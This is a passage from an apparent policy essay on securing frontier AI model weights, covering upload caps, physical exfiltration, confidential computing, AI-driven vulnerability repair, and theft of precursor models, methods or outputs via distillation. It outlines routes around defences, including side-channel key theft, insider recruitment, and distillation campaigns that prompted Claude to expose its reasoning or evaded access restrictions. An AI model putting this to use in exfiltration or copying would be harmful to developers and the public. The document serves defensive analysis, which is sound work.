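If a thief has a 1 per cent chance of being caught each day, a theft that takes 2.5 years has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, one that takes 58 days has a 56 per cent chance, and one that takes nine days has a 91 per cent chance. One per cent may be too high, given how long RAND says state-level intruders usually go unnoticed. At 0.1 per cent a day, even the 2.5-year theft succeeds 40 per cent of the time. A cap therefore depends heavily on people watching for thieves while it slows them down.

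Models may also get smaller. Dean expected the leading models to grow until early 2027 and then shrink, as automated research found more efficient methods. If very superhuman AI fitted into 1 terabyte, all the times in the table would be ten times shorter, and a cap on outgoing data built for today's models might be far too loose. A developer that builds its security in advance can avoid this problem by buying equipment whose limit it can lower later, and by making sure that its researchers could still work with a tenth of the outgoing data.

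Defenders can make copying harder too. Greenblatt suggests regularly reshuffling the weights in ways that don't change what the model does, so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together. Brown and colleagues considered this kind of defence promising, but preferred a hidden watermark in the weights because it takes few resources and is reasonably robust. After a theft, a watermark only shows whose model it was. That might deter a company that wants to sell the stolen model, but a state that runs it in a closed military facility has no reason to let anyone check for it.

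### The door and the road between sites

Limiting how much data can leave by cable doesn't stop someone from carrying the model's file out on a hard drive. Greenblatt proposes a data centre with a single entrance and thick concrete walls, from which nothing leaves except people. Guards search and scan everyone on the way out, and staff inside work in groups of five who watch one another. He admits that someone could still use a storage device without metal in it to carry the file out. Data centres also constantly replace failed parts, and if nothing may leave, the developer has to destroy those parts on site.

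Here a determined state can use its money again. It can recruit a guard, threaten a technician or place someone in the firm that services the cooling system. The cap therefore pushes a surge towards people and buildings, where the defence has to rely on vetting and strict entry rules.

Developers also move weights themselves. A company that serves a model from five data centres has to copy every new version to all five. If it sends a 10-terabyte model to another site every day, that link alone needs about 930 megabits a second, and a thief who could use it unnoticed could steal the model in a day. AI 2027 sensibly sets its theft during an update, when large transfers are expected. A developer could send only what has changed, or use a dedicated link that goes nowhere else. Greenblatt prefers to train the model in one data centre, with even stricter limits, and carry it physically to the one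 that serves customers. That is easy to do once for a finished model but much harder for one that is updated daily.

### Encryption while the chips compute

A developer can encrypt weights stored on a disk or sent over a cable, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a protected part of the chip. Before the developer sends the key, the chip proves which software it is running. An administrator who copies the machine's memory, or a thief who takes the drive, gets encrypted data.

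Encryption helps most where the upload limit is weakest, when copies are carried out of the building or moved between sites. But it shifts some of the risk to the key, which is typically only 32 bytes. Like a research method that fits on a page, a key is small enough to pass through any cap. A thief who already has an encrypted copy needs only the key, and could steal it months later. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, attackers extract keys from Nvidia's confidential computing system through a side channel and decrypt the weights in China. Aschenbrenner's warning about side channels concerns real hardware. Developers should therefore cap encrypted copies as tightly as unencrypted ones.

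The SL5 draft identifies two relevant gaps in present chips. Memory isolation still depends on the host computer's processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose a model running on a sound Nvidia chip. Chip makers also don't promise to stop physical attacks, so a technician with tools and time alone with a server may still get at the weights. A state would try to recruit such a technician if the cable was too slow for stealing the weights. Dean assumed that American AI companies were already relying partly on Nvidia's system, and still rated most of them too weak to stop insiders.

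## Whether AI fixes flaws faster than attackers can use them

Upload limits, memory isolation and AI reviewers all run on software, and a single flaw can defeat any of them. If AI finds and repairs such flaws before attackers can use them, a state with billions of dollars to spend will have fewer ways to break in. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, a defence that was strong when the developer built it could be weak a year later.

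### From a flaw to an installed repair

Someone first has to find a flaw and check that it is real. An attacker then writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in or take control. A defender writes a patch, tests it and releases it, and then the owner of every machine that runs the software has to install the patch.

Attackers have less to do than defenders. An exploit that works half the time may be good enough, even if it sometimes crashes the target. A patch has to close the hole without breaking anything that customers rely on, so large organisations test it before they install it. Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, because they can compare the old and new versions and then attack everybody who hasn't updated. This used to take skilled people, but according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), Google has found at least one criminal or state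 operation in which AI turns newly released patches into working attacks with no human involved.

Installing a patch can be slow even when it is ready. In November 2026, details of a serious flaw in Java, which runs a large share of the world's business software, leaked before the planned announcement. Java's maintainers released fixes the same afternoon. But the flaw was in the program that runs Java code, and companies keep copies of it inside thousands of containers, which are applications packaged with the software they need. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explained on 20 November that the usual scanning tools wouldn't find the flaw and that owners had to replace every copy.

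Most of these difficulties disappear if the developer finds the flaw before release. Attackers have no copy to attack and no old version to compare with the fixed one, and customers have nothing to install. This is the main reason to think that AI will eventually favour defenders. If a company searches its new code with a model as good as the attackers' models, the attackers will find few flaws that the company hasn't already removed.

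### A disagreement about how long the bad period lasts

In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026), security specialist Bruce Schneier expects security to get worse before it gets better. He says finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them. Many devices can't be patched, and owners neglect many others. In the long run, though, he thinks AI will write more secure software and check it as a normal part of development, giving defenders the advantage.

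Whether AI fixes flaws faster than attackers can use them depends on five unknowns, Schneier argues in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026). They include how well AI will learn to write secure code, how fast it can produce patches that people trust, and how common the harder flaws are. He described the code that AI produced on request at the time as "generally filled with vulnerabilities". The fifth unknown is whether anyone can stop attackers from manipulating the defenders' own AI, a problem he suspects may never be solved.

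The economist Robin Hanson states the pessimistic view more bluntly in *The Coming Hackastrophe*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias: "Attack beats defense." He bases this on what security experts have told him. He argues that programmers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software but were in a hurry, that the human work needed to find the holes protected what they wrote, and that AI removes this protection. He expects a period of perhaps a few years in which anyone can cheaply hack most software and companies respond by offering fewer programs with fewer features.

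Hanson also expects companies to use AI to rewrite their code to safer designs, which would end the period when attackers have the advantage. His view is therefore closer to Schneier's than the slogan suggests, since both expect attackers to gain first and software to improve afterwards. Hanson is gloomier about the transition because there is little secure software for AI to learn from. One of his readers objected that defenders can also use AI to watch traffic and block intruders while repairs are under way. Schneier proposes the same for old software that nobody can fix.

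For an AI developer, the length of the transition matters more than how it ends. If very superhuman AI arrives during it, the software protecting the weights will date from a period when attackers have the advantage. Manheim makes the same point about society at large in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, arguing that a balance that eventually favours defence won't help anyone in the short term.

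### What AI repaired in a contest

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the best controlled test of whether AI can repair software as well as break it. In its AI Cyber Challenge, teams built systems to find and patch flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems were tested on real open-source programs totalling 54 million lines of code, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The systems ran for about 143 hours, according to *SoK* (2026), a later study of the contest.

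DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, about 80 per cent of those they found. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11. All 11 were in programs written in Java, according to the *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* from Trail of Bits, the company that came second. The systems patched none of the six real flaws in C, an older language used for much of the world's basic software, including the core of most operating systems. The sample is tiny, but an AI developer would most need help with C.

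The contest is good evidence that repair needn't be much slower than discovery when a machine does both. But it left out the slow parts of repair, because the organisers could test each patch against flaws they had planted, and no maintainer had to be persuaded that a patch was safe. Afterwards DARPA paid the finalists to use their systems on important open-source software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive, while newer AI models were finding thousands.

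### What AI repaired in the field

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes as strikingly capable at security work. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 partners so that they could repair important software first, an effort it called Project Glasswing. Anthropic also used the model itself to search open-source projects for flaws.

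OpenAI has a comparable programme, Daybreak. In its open-source branch, human engineers review the AI's findings before the maintainers see them. In October 2026 OpenAI ran a separate experiment on Linux, the operating system kernel used by Android phones and most cloud servers. Its agents searched the parts of Linux that an ordinary user can reach, which make up about 7 per cent of the kernel's more than 40 million lines of code.

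| Effort | Flaws reported by AI | Confirmed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA final, planted flaws | 54 of 63 | All 54 | 43 patches |
| DARPA final, real flaws | 18 | All 18 | 11 patches |
| Glasswing, open-source software, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms checked | 629 patched by maintainers |
| Daybreak, 41 open-source projects, August 2026 | 858 | No separate count | 263 patches written, 143 accepted |
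| OpenAI's Linux experiment, after ten days | 2,308 | 1,724 reproduced, 948 of them distinct flaws with working exploits | 61 patched, 43 more in testing |

The published counts only follow flaws until they are patched. Anthropic (2026) warns, on the dashboard where it tracks the findings, that a patch released by the maintainers isn't necessarily widely installed. So the evidence for all of these programmes lacks the number that matters most for security, the share of vulnerable machines that have since been fixed.

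In the Glasswing figures, the number of flaws falls sharply at each stage of the work. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, who had patched 12 per cent of them. The bottleneck is the people who check the findings and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged in May that some maintainers had asked the company to report more slowly. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, but that average excludes unpatched flaws, which were the majority.

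Anthropic's numbers have critics. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, found only 217 marked as fixed in the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard, 15 more than in September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also lists 1,654 findings marked as duplicates. The ledger covers only the findings that Anthropic has made public, about a fifth of the total, which may explain part of the gap between 217 and 629. Both numbers are small. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

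It is also unclear how many of the findings matter. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among flaws both had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The maintainers of curl, a program for moving data over the internet, rejected outright 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanner that leaves the checking to maintainers. By contrast, outside firms had judged 94 per cent of findings valid. Both figures could be right, since the firms were checking whether a bug was real, while curl's maintainers were deciding whether it was a security problem in their program.

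The bottleneck also creates a risk. Outside firms have confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but only 1,862 of these have gone to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,000 or so will be duplicates or trivial. The rest are exploitable flaws in widely used software that nobody else knows to fix, and a list of them would be very valuable to a spy who couldn't get the weights.

### Owners repair faster than volunteers

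Repair goes much better when the company that finds a flaw also owns the code. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Companies using a public Anthropic model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they didn't need volunteers, according to Anthropic. *OpenAI wants AI to fix vulnerabilities, not just find them*, from Help Net Security, gives a much larger figure for OpenAI's tool, more than 500,000 findings fixed across 30,000 codebases, but a program decided what counted as fixed, and the total doesn't distinguish dangerous flaws from trivial ones.

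Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November 2026, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (13 November 2026). Linux maintainers also seem to be coping better than most volunteers, perhaps because large companies employ many of them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in November that fixes were now arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*.

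The evidence contradicts a simple version of Hanson's slogan. AI-assisted repair is fast when one organisation controls the code, testing and release, but slow when the finder has to convince an overworked maintainer they don't know. Google reached a similar conclusion when it built CodeMender, an agent that writes patches as well as finding flaws. In October 2025, Google DeepMind announced that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, with people reviewing each one. That was a respectable number for the time, but Google wasn't yet dealing with nearly as many flaws as are being found now. Big Sleep, its earlier flaw-finding agent, had reported only about 20 by then.

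### What attackers can do with the same models

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to complete an attack with many steps, as somebody stealing weights would. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both. Five weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Schneier wrote that the institute had since found comparable abilities in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. A simulated network is easier to attack than a real one whose staff fight back, but these tests leave little doubt that a model can link the steps of an attack without human guidance.

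In May 2026 Google confirmed the first known case of criminals using AI to find a previously unknown flaw and build an attack on it. The flaw let them get around two-factor authentication, the second check many websites make after the password, as The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* reported.

The cost of an exploit has also fallen a lot. OpenAI's Linux experiment produced 948 exploits, each of which lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) puts the total cost at $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per exploit. The cheapest zero-days that RAND found on sale in 2024 cost $10,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the fall in cost, since OpenAI's figure leaves out its researchers' labour and an exploit of this type is only one step in an attack.

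Even so, this should change how people read RAND's scale, on which a large supply of zero-days separates the most capable states from criminal syndicates. At OpenAI's cost per exploit, a syndicate's $1 million budget would buy nearly 800. Once criminals can run such a model, a large supply of zero-days is no longer limited to states. A state with a stockpile loses some of its advantage over criminals, but it can much more cheaply replace any flaw that a defender fixes.

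Few of the newly found flaws are known to have been used in attacks so far. Of roughly 95,000 flaws that received official identifiers in 2026, only about 200 had entered the US government's list of flaws known to be exploited. VulnCheck counted two exploited flaws among the 442 it could trace to Anthropic. These figures are more reassuring about crime than about spying, because the list contains only attacks that somebody noticed. A group that Google suspects of links to China exploited an unknown flaw in VMware vCenter, software for managing large numbers of servers, for more than two months before a fix existed. Google also reported in October that the number of flaws under attack had risen roughly in step with disclosures, which had more than doubled since January.

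### Whether flaws ever run out

Patching helps most if the number of findable flaws is limited, because the defender's model and the attacker's model will then mostly find the same ones, and each patch removes a flaw the attacker could have used. If flaws are practically unlimited, the attacker will find others to use.

There is evidence both that flaws are scarce enough for different searchers to keep finding the same ones and that they are plentiful. The team behind OpenSSH, the standard tool for logging in to remote servers, has seen several cases in which AI found a flaw and a different researcher then found it independently. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a two-month effort to repair critical flaws in the web programming language PHP, which the security company Wiz had also found. Glasswing has also had a growing number of duplicates. But when OpenAI checked 200 claimed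 exploits from an early run of its Linux experiment, 20 had gained full control through a different unknown flaw from the one the agent was supposed to use. If agents find extra flaws that often, flaws must be fairly common. OpenAI also found that stronger models find more of them.

A small calculation shows how complete the repairs have to be. Suppose that an attacker's AI finds *m* usable flaws in the type of software that guards a target, and that the defender has already repaired each one with probability *q*. The chance that at least one is still open is

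$$P = 1 - q^{m}$$

In the table, *m* is 20. The last column is for a target with three separate layers. The attacker has 20 flaws to try in each layer and needs one open flaw in every layer.

| Share of flaws already repaired | One layer | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | 88% | 68% |
| 95% | 64% | 26% |
| 99% | 18% | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 2% | Under 0.001% |

The first row uses the share of Glasswing's reported flaws that maintainers had patched. At that level, patching barely hinders a determined attacker. The benefit comes when 95 to 99 per cent of flaws are patched, or at a much lower share if the defence has several layers that don't share software. The model assumes that flaws are independent, so it overestimates the defender's security where one supplier's code runs in every layer.

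No company will patch 99 per cent of the flaws in everything it uses. It might manage that in a small amount of code, so reducing the amount of code is probably as important as repairing it. Hanson predicts that frightened companies will cut features out of their products. This would be a good plan for the machines that hold model weights, since they don't need most of what a normal server runs.

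### Removing whole kinds of flaw

Repairing flaws one by one does not make software less prone to new ones. Two more fundamental repairs are meant to rule out entire kinds of flaw, but the labour they take has made them too expensive for most software.

Programmers can rewrite code in a memory-safe language such as Rust or Java. In C, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for some data, or keep using memory after giving it up, and attackers can use either mistake to take control. Memory-safe languages prevent nearly all of these mistakes. They account for about two thirds of the 95 Glasswing flaws that Anthropic lists with official public identifiers. That share is probably inflated, because many of the projects Anthropic searched are in C, but it gives an idea of how many flaws a rewrite could remove.

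AI can also make old code safer without a full rewrite. In 2023 attackers used an overflow in libwebp, a widely used program for reading images, to break into iPhones. CodeMender has since added markers to part of libwebp that make the compiler check the size of each piece of data. Google DeepMind says these checks would have made that flaw, and most other overflows in the marked parts, permanently unusable. An attack can still crash the marked code, but a crash doesn't give away the file.

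Rewriting the software in a memory-safe language would not remove the remaining third of the listed flaws. One of the most serious was in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and it let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. The program handled its memory correctly but checked the wrong thing. Two of the listed memory errors were in Rust programs, which was possible because Rust lets programmers switch the protection off where they need to. The November flaw was in Java, which is also memory-safe, but its makers had replaced one common operation with hand-written machine code for speed. On certain recent processors, that code wrote 62 bytes too far.

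Formal verification goes further by proving that a program meets its specification, an exact mathematical statement of what it must do, in every possible case. The method is unusually suitable for AI labour because a computer checks each step of the proof, and a sound checker will reject a false proof even if an untrusted AI wrote it.

Verification has been rare because it takes so much labour. In 2009 a group in Australia finished proving the correctness of seL4, an operating system kernel of under 10,000 lines, after about 20 person-years of work on the proof. Linux is more than 4,000 times as long, and proving it correct at the same rate would take over 80,000 person-years. If AI can do most of this work, it becomes reasonable to verify at least the few programs that release decryption keys, count outgoing data or approve new software. Manheim complains that nobody has made a serious effort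 to replace critical infrastructure with verified code, although people have known how to for decades.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which people still have to write or at least check. A specification might limit how much data a program sends out each day but omit what happens when the clock resets. A proof also assumes that the processor works as documented, and specifications usually leave out side channels. Nor can a proof about a program stop an administrator with valid credentials from using it as designed to copy the file.

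### What this means for an AI developer

Unlike almost everyone else, a company that builds the strongest models can use each new model to look for flaws in its own software before anyone outside has access to one as good, and can fix them the same day. Its position is like Mozilla's, except that it has a better model and doesn't have to wait for browser users to install updates.

An attacker's model doesn't have to be far behind, though. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that two leading Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best models on cyber tasks. Anyone can download these models and use them without a company monitoring what they do. A developer can therefore probably count on a lead of at most four to seven months over a criminal gang. A state might have unpublished models closer to the frontier, and if it steals a precursor model, the developer loses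 its lead over that state.

The time a developer needs depends on who can make each repair. The figures in the table are rough estimates from the cases above.

| What needs repair | Who can repair it | Time from search to installed repair |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own code | The developer | Days or weeks |
| Open-source programs | The developer, in its own copy, or the maintainers for everyone | Weeks, or up to about four and a half months through the maintainers |
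| Commercial programs | The supplier | Weeks or months |
| Firmware, the software built into chips and other hardware | The manufacturer, after which the developer has to update each machine | Months |
| Circuits | The chip company | Years |

The figure of four and a half months comes from the software industry's usual timetable. Whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainers 90 days to patch it and, once there is a patch, waits around 45 more days before publishing details so that people can install it. A repair that takes this long exceeds the shortest lead in the AI Security Institute's estimate. But an AI developer doesn't have to wait. OpenAI's agents wrote a patch for every exploitable flaw they found in Linux, and a developer can test such a patch on its own copy and install it while the maintainers are still reading the report. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, already offers paying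 customers AI-written patches before its engineers have finished testing them. On machines that hold weights, patching this quickly is worth the occasional breakage.

Three months of exclusive use is therefore probably enough for the software that a developer writes or can modify, if it has already cut that software down to a small size. Six months might also be enough for most commercial programs, if the suppliers cooperate. No plausible head start is long enough to fix flaws in the chips' circuits. For those, a developer can only choose its chips carefully, put several layers of protection in front of them and keep strangers away from the machines.

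A developer's head start runs from when it begins searching for flaws until anyone outside gets a model of the same ability, including from a competitor. For Mythos Preview, that happened within about five weeks of the announcement, by which time GPT-5.5 was on sale. OpenAI can monitor its customers and refuse some requests, so this doesn't end the head start as completely as an open-weight release would. Still, a developer that wants three full months needs either a large lead or an agreement with its competitors on release dates. It also needs a new head start for every generation, since each stronger model finds flaws that the last one missed.

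If AI research speeds up sharply, the leading developer's advantage could grow from months to the equivalent of years, and it would then be able to improve its security much more in the same calendar time. Defences have to hold against the attacker's model, so a developer whose very superhuman AI has reviewed its code has little to fear from a rival whose model is merely good at hacking. This is the strongest form of the argument for AI-assisted defence, but it assumes that the rival has not stolen anything in the meantime.

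Suppliers may be a bigger obstacle to fixing flaws before attackers use them than open-source code is. A developer can search its own code for flaws, but it usually can't see the source code of a management tool like VMware's or of the firmware in a power controller. In November 2026, attackers were exploiting a critical flaw in Puppet Enterprise, which companies use to configure all their machines from one place. A flaw there exposes every machine the product manages. The same week, someone slipped a program that steals passwords into two releases of Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents. Prompt patching doesn't help against that, because a company that installs new releases quickly would install the malicious ones too. A company also needs to inspect every incoming release, which a strong model could do, and to keep the system that builds its software separate from the systems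 that hold weights.

Patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it to get in. The group that used the vCenter flaw was inside some networks for over two months before a patch existed, and it may have left itself other ways to return. After patching, a developer therefore still has to search for intruders, replace passwords and keys, and rebuild important machines from copies of the software that it has reason to believe the intruders haven't altered.

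## Stealing an earlier model, the methods or the outputs instead

A developer could lose its lead even if it repaired its software, capped its outgoing data and kept its best model's file from being stolen. A rival could steal a weaker model before the strict defences are ready, learn the developer's methods, or copy the best model's abilities from its answers.

Each route also makes the final weights worth less to the rival, because their value to it is only what they add to whatever it can get another way. In the earlier formula, an attacker spends less when the weights are worth less. The attacker who valued them at $37 billion spent $10 billion and had an 86 per cent chance of stealing them. If a substitute supplies half of that value, the attacker spends $6.5 billion and still has a 73 per cent chance. The chance falls below 20 per cent only when the substitute supplies about five sixths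 of the value, so a mediocre substitute does little to protect the weights.

### A precursor model stolen first

The LessWrong user tlevin suggested that policy on catastrophic AI risk might reduce to transparency and security for any model that could dramatically speed up research. In tlevin's view, if a model could lead to AI far beyond human level within about a year, the public had a right to know that it existed, but nobody should be able to steal it, because several owners would all feel pressure to rush ahead.

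Another commenter described how this could happen. A company builds a model that speeds up AI research tenfold, mainly for commercial reasons, and guards it weakly. China steals it immediately. The US government then secures the company's later models, but China's own AI research is now much faster. To stay ahead, the United States races to build AI much smarter than humans. The commenter argued that if extreme security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position, and could probably have delayed wildly superhuman AI for longer.

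The commenter doubted that a developer with poor security would stop to improve it before going further, especially if AI advances quickly. The commenter also thought this would be a bad time to pause, and that it would be better to pause later, when the developer already has transformative AI.

Another comment, apparently by tlevin, gives a numerical example of a similar theft. Company or country X has an AI that can automate 90 per cent of AI research tasks. At full speed, X needs 4 months to train a much better model and another 4 to train one that is basically superintelligent. Company or country Y steals the first model's weights but has only a fifth of X's computing power, so each step takes it 20 months. Without the weights, Y would have needed about 18 months just to build a model as good as the first.

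If these figures are right, the theft hardly seems to matter, because X finishes in 8 months and Y finishes in 40 months with the weights and 58 without them. But neither side can be sure of the figures. X's 80 per cent confidence range is 2 to 8 months for each of its own steps and 5 to 80 months for each of Y's. The range for Y to build the first model by itself is 12 to 24 months. The second row of the table uses the end of each range that is worst for X.

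| Months until superintelligence | X at full speed | Y with the weights | Y without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 8 | 40 | 58 |
| Worst case for X | 16 | 10 | 22 |

X could lose if the theft happens, but otherwise it wins even in the worst case. That case is unlikely, because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction, but a government that fears permanent defeat would plan for it.

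The comment counts Y's fastest step once instead of twice, and concludes that X can rely on 17 months without the theft and 5 with it. With 17 months for work that takes 8 at full speed, X can use just over half of its computing power for safety, while with 5 months it can spare none. Without the theft, X also has a year longer to negotiate. Counting the step twice changes these figures to 22 and 10 months, but the theft shortens X's time by 12 months either way.

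The result depends heavily on Y's computing power. With the weights, Y would need 16 months if it had half as much computing power as X. If it had as much as X, it would need 8 months and could win without any luck. The comment also assumes that X knows about the theft. If X didn't know, it might think its lead was safe and slow down to be careful, and Y could overtake it.

A rival with a stolen precursor still has good reason to steal the final model. At the central estimates Y is 32 months behind, so the precursor is a poor substitute, and having it might also help Y break in. But a thief may have to choose between the two. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short list of motives that he admits is hasty, Banerjee notes that a developer would tighten its security after a theft, so the attacker might have only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if it had many. A patient state with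 one chance might wait for a better model, but if it expects that model to be much better protected, it should steal early.

Banerjee thinks the best target is a model that its developer uses internally but hasn't released, particularly if it speeds up research. His example is a model that makes AI research five times faster, which would help a lagging country overtake the leader. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, makes much the same argument. It adds that a Chinese company could use a stolen model to train smaller ones that need less computing power, partly getting around American export controls on chips. Y would still need large data centres to train the stolen model's successors.

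### Methods that fit in someone's head

A rival can steal the methods for building a model instead of the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call such methods algorithmic insights. They report that for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival whose methods are two years old needs eight times as much computing power as the leader to train an equally good model. Stealing the methods removes that handicap but does not relieve a shortage of chips.

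The handicap would grow much faster in the precursor period. If AI made this kind of progress ten times faster, a rival would fall behind by a factor of about 2.4 every month. A spy who reported regularly would then be far more useful than one who delivered a single set of documents.

Methods are hard to guard mainly because they are so small. Dean's forecast for AI 2027 compares about 1 kilobyte for secrets with 2 terabytes a month for weights. Even if uploads are limited to 1 megabit a second, a kilobyte gets out in less than a hundredth of a second. Secrets can also leak without a network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways methods could leak, and the experts they consulted rated spying through people and other non-technical routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. Much of the danger comes from employees who unintentionally say too much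 at a conference or over dinner.

The researchers define five insight security levels, each matched to the RAND attacker class of the same number.

| Insight security level | What it adds | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Basic security and good industry practice | Minimal |
| 3 | Formal classification of information, a programme against insider threats, separated networks, checks on suppliers | Substantial, but feasible for an ordinary company |
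| 4 and 5 | Isolated and shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, limits on researchers' travel and communication | Likely to reshape the organisation, and may need government help |

The main principle at every level from 2 upwards is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the upper levels this disrupts work more than protecting weights does, because a developer can put a file behind a narrow interface, but researchers think by talking to each other. These levels add to the ones for weights instead of replacing them, partly because someone who has the weights can infer some of the methods that produced them.

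A company could reasonably choose, for example, level 4 security for its weights and level 2 for its methods. This would be weak against a rival with plenty of chips, because the rival would try to steal the methods instead.

Stolen methods are therefore a good substitute for the weights if the thief has enough computing power to train a model, and they should reduce its incentive to steal the weights. A state that can run a model but can't train one gains little from the methods and wants the weights as much as before. Banerjee adds that a thief learns little from the weights alone beyond the model's architecture, unless the developer trained the model on its internal documents, in which case the thief might be able to ask the model about them. But he thinks anyone who can steal the weights has probably taken many of the methods as well.

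### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can train its own model on another model's answers without a break-in, because it can open accounts like any customer. Developers commonly use this technique, called distillation, to make cheaper versions of their own models.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models in this way. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to Just Security. OpenAI also said that Chinese companies had gone beyond collecting a model's reasoning and now combined several stages of generating, cleaning and training on data, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial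 intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google DeepMind reported "intellectual-property theft" of its systems but didn't say who was responsible, according to Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats*.

Anthropic reported much larger figures in September, this time naming seven Chinese companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists Anthropic's figures for several of them.

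| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

According to Anthropic, Alibaba's accounts added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude show its step-by-step reasoning before it answered. Reasoning is more useful than answers for training a copy, because the copy can learn how to reach a result. Anthropic also said Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies.

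Stealing a model's outputs is cheap by the standards of espionage. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million tokens for Anthropic's Fable model. At that price, if each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the whole campaign would have cost about $7.6 million, less than RAND's $10 million budget for a single OC4 operation.

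Days before Anthropic's report, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies, described copying as the core of those companies' strategy, and said that it greatly shortened development and reduced its cost. They thought the Chinese government probably knew. Some of the details need care, because the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in early 2025 and GPT-5 in August of that year. China rejects the accusations and, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), has promised "countermeasures" if America uses them to contain Chinese developers.

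The counts of exchanges show how much the companies asked, but they are a much weaker guide to how much their models gained. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Mint that China is "in effect, stealing the weights of our best AI models". That overstates it, because a company copying a model this way still needs a reasonably good model of its own and the chips to train it further, and it learns only what the original shows in its answers.

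Anthropic emphasises that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. This is a bigger problem for the public than for the copier, since a military user would probably want the safeguards gone. The copier loses more when the original refuses to demonstrate an ability at all. Anthropic said that Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, its most advanced model, but couldn't easily get past the defences and turned to the older Opus 4.6. This is one developer's account of its own success, but it suggests that a company can sell a model and still withhold some of its most dangerous skills. The protection isn't complete, though, as the agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

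The agencies advise developers to watch for unusual accounts, share what they find and subtly degrade their answers to suspected copiers. But according to Tom's Hardware, copiers also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts. A developer also can't easily tell a copier from its honest customers. Upload limits don't help either, because the developer has to send answers out to its customers.

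Copying a model from its outputs reduces the incentive to steal its weights only while the developer sells access to it. If the developer keeps a very superhuman model on an isolated network, as the SL5 standard requires, outsiders can't query it. Rivals then lose the easiest substitute for theft just when the weights are most valuable, and must either steal them or build on whatever they took earlier.

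### Whether strong security calms a race

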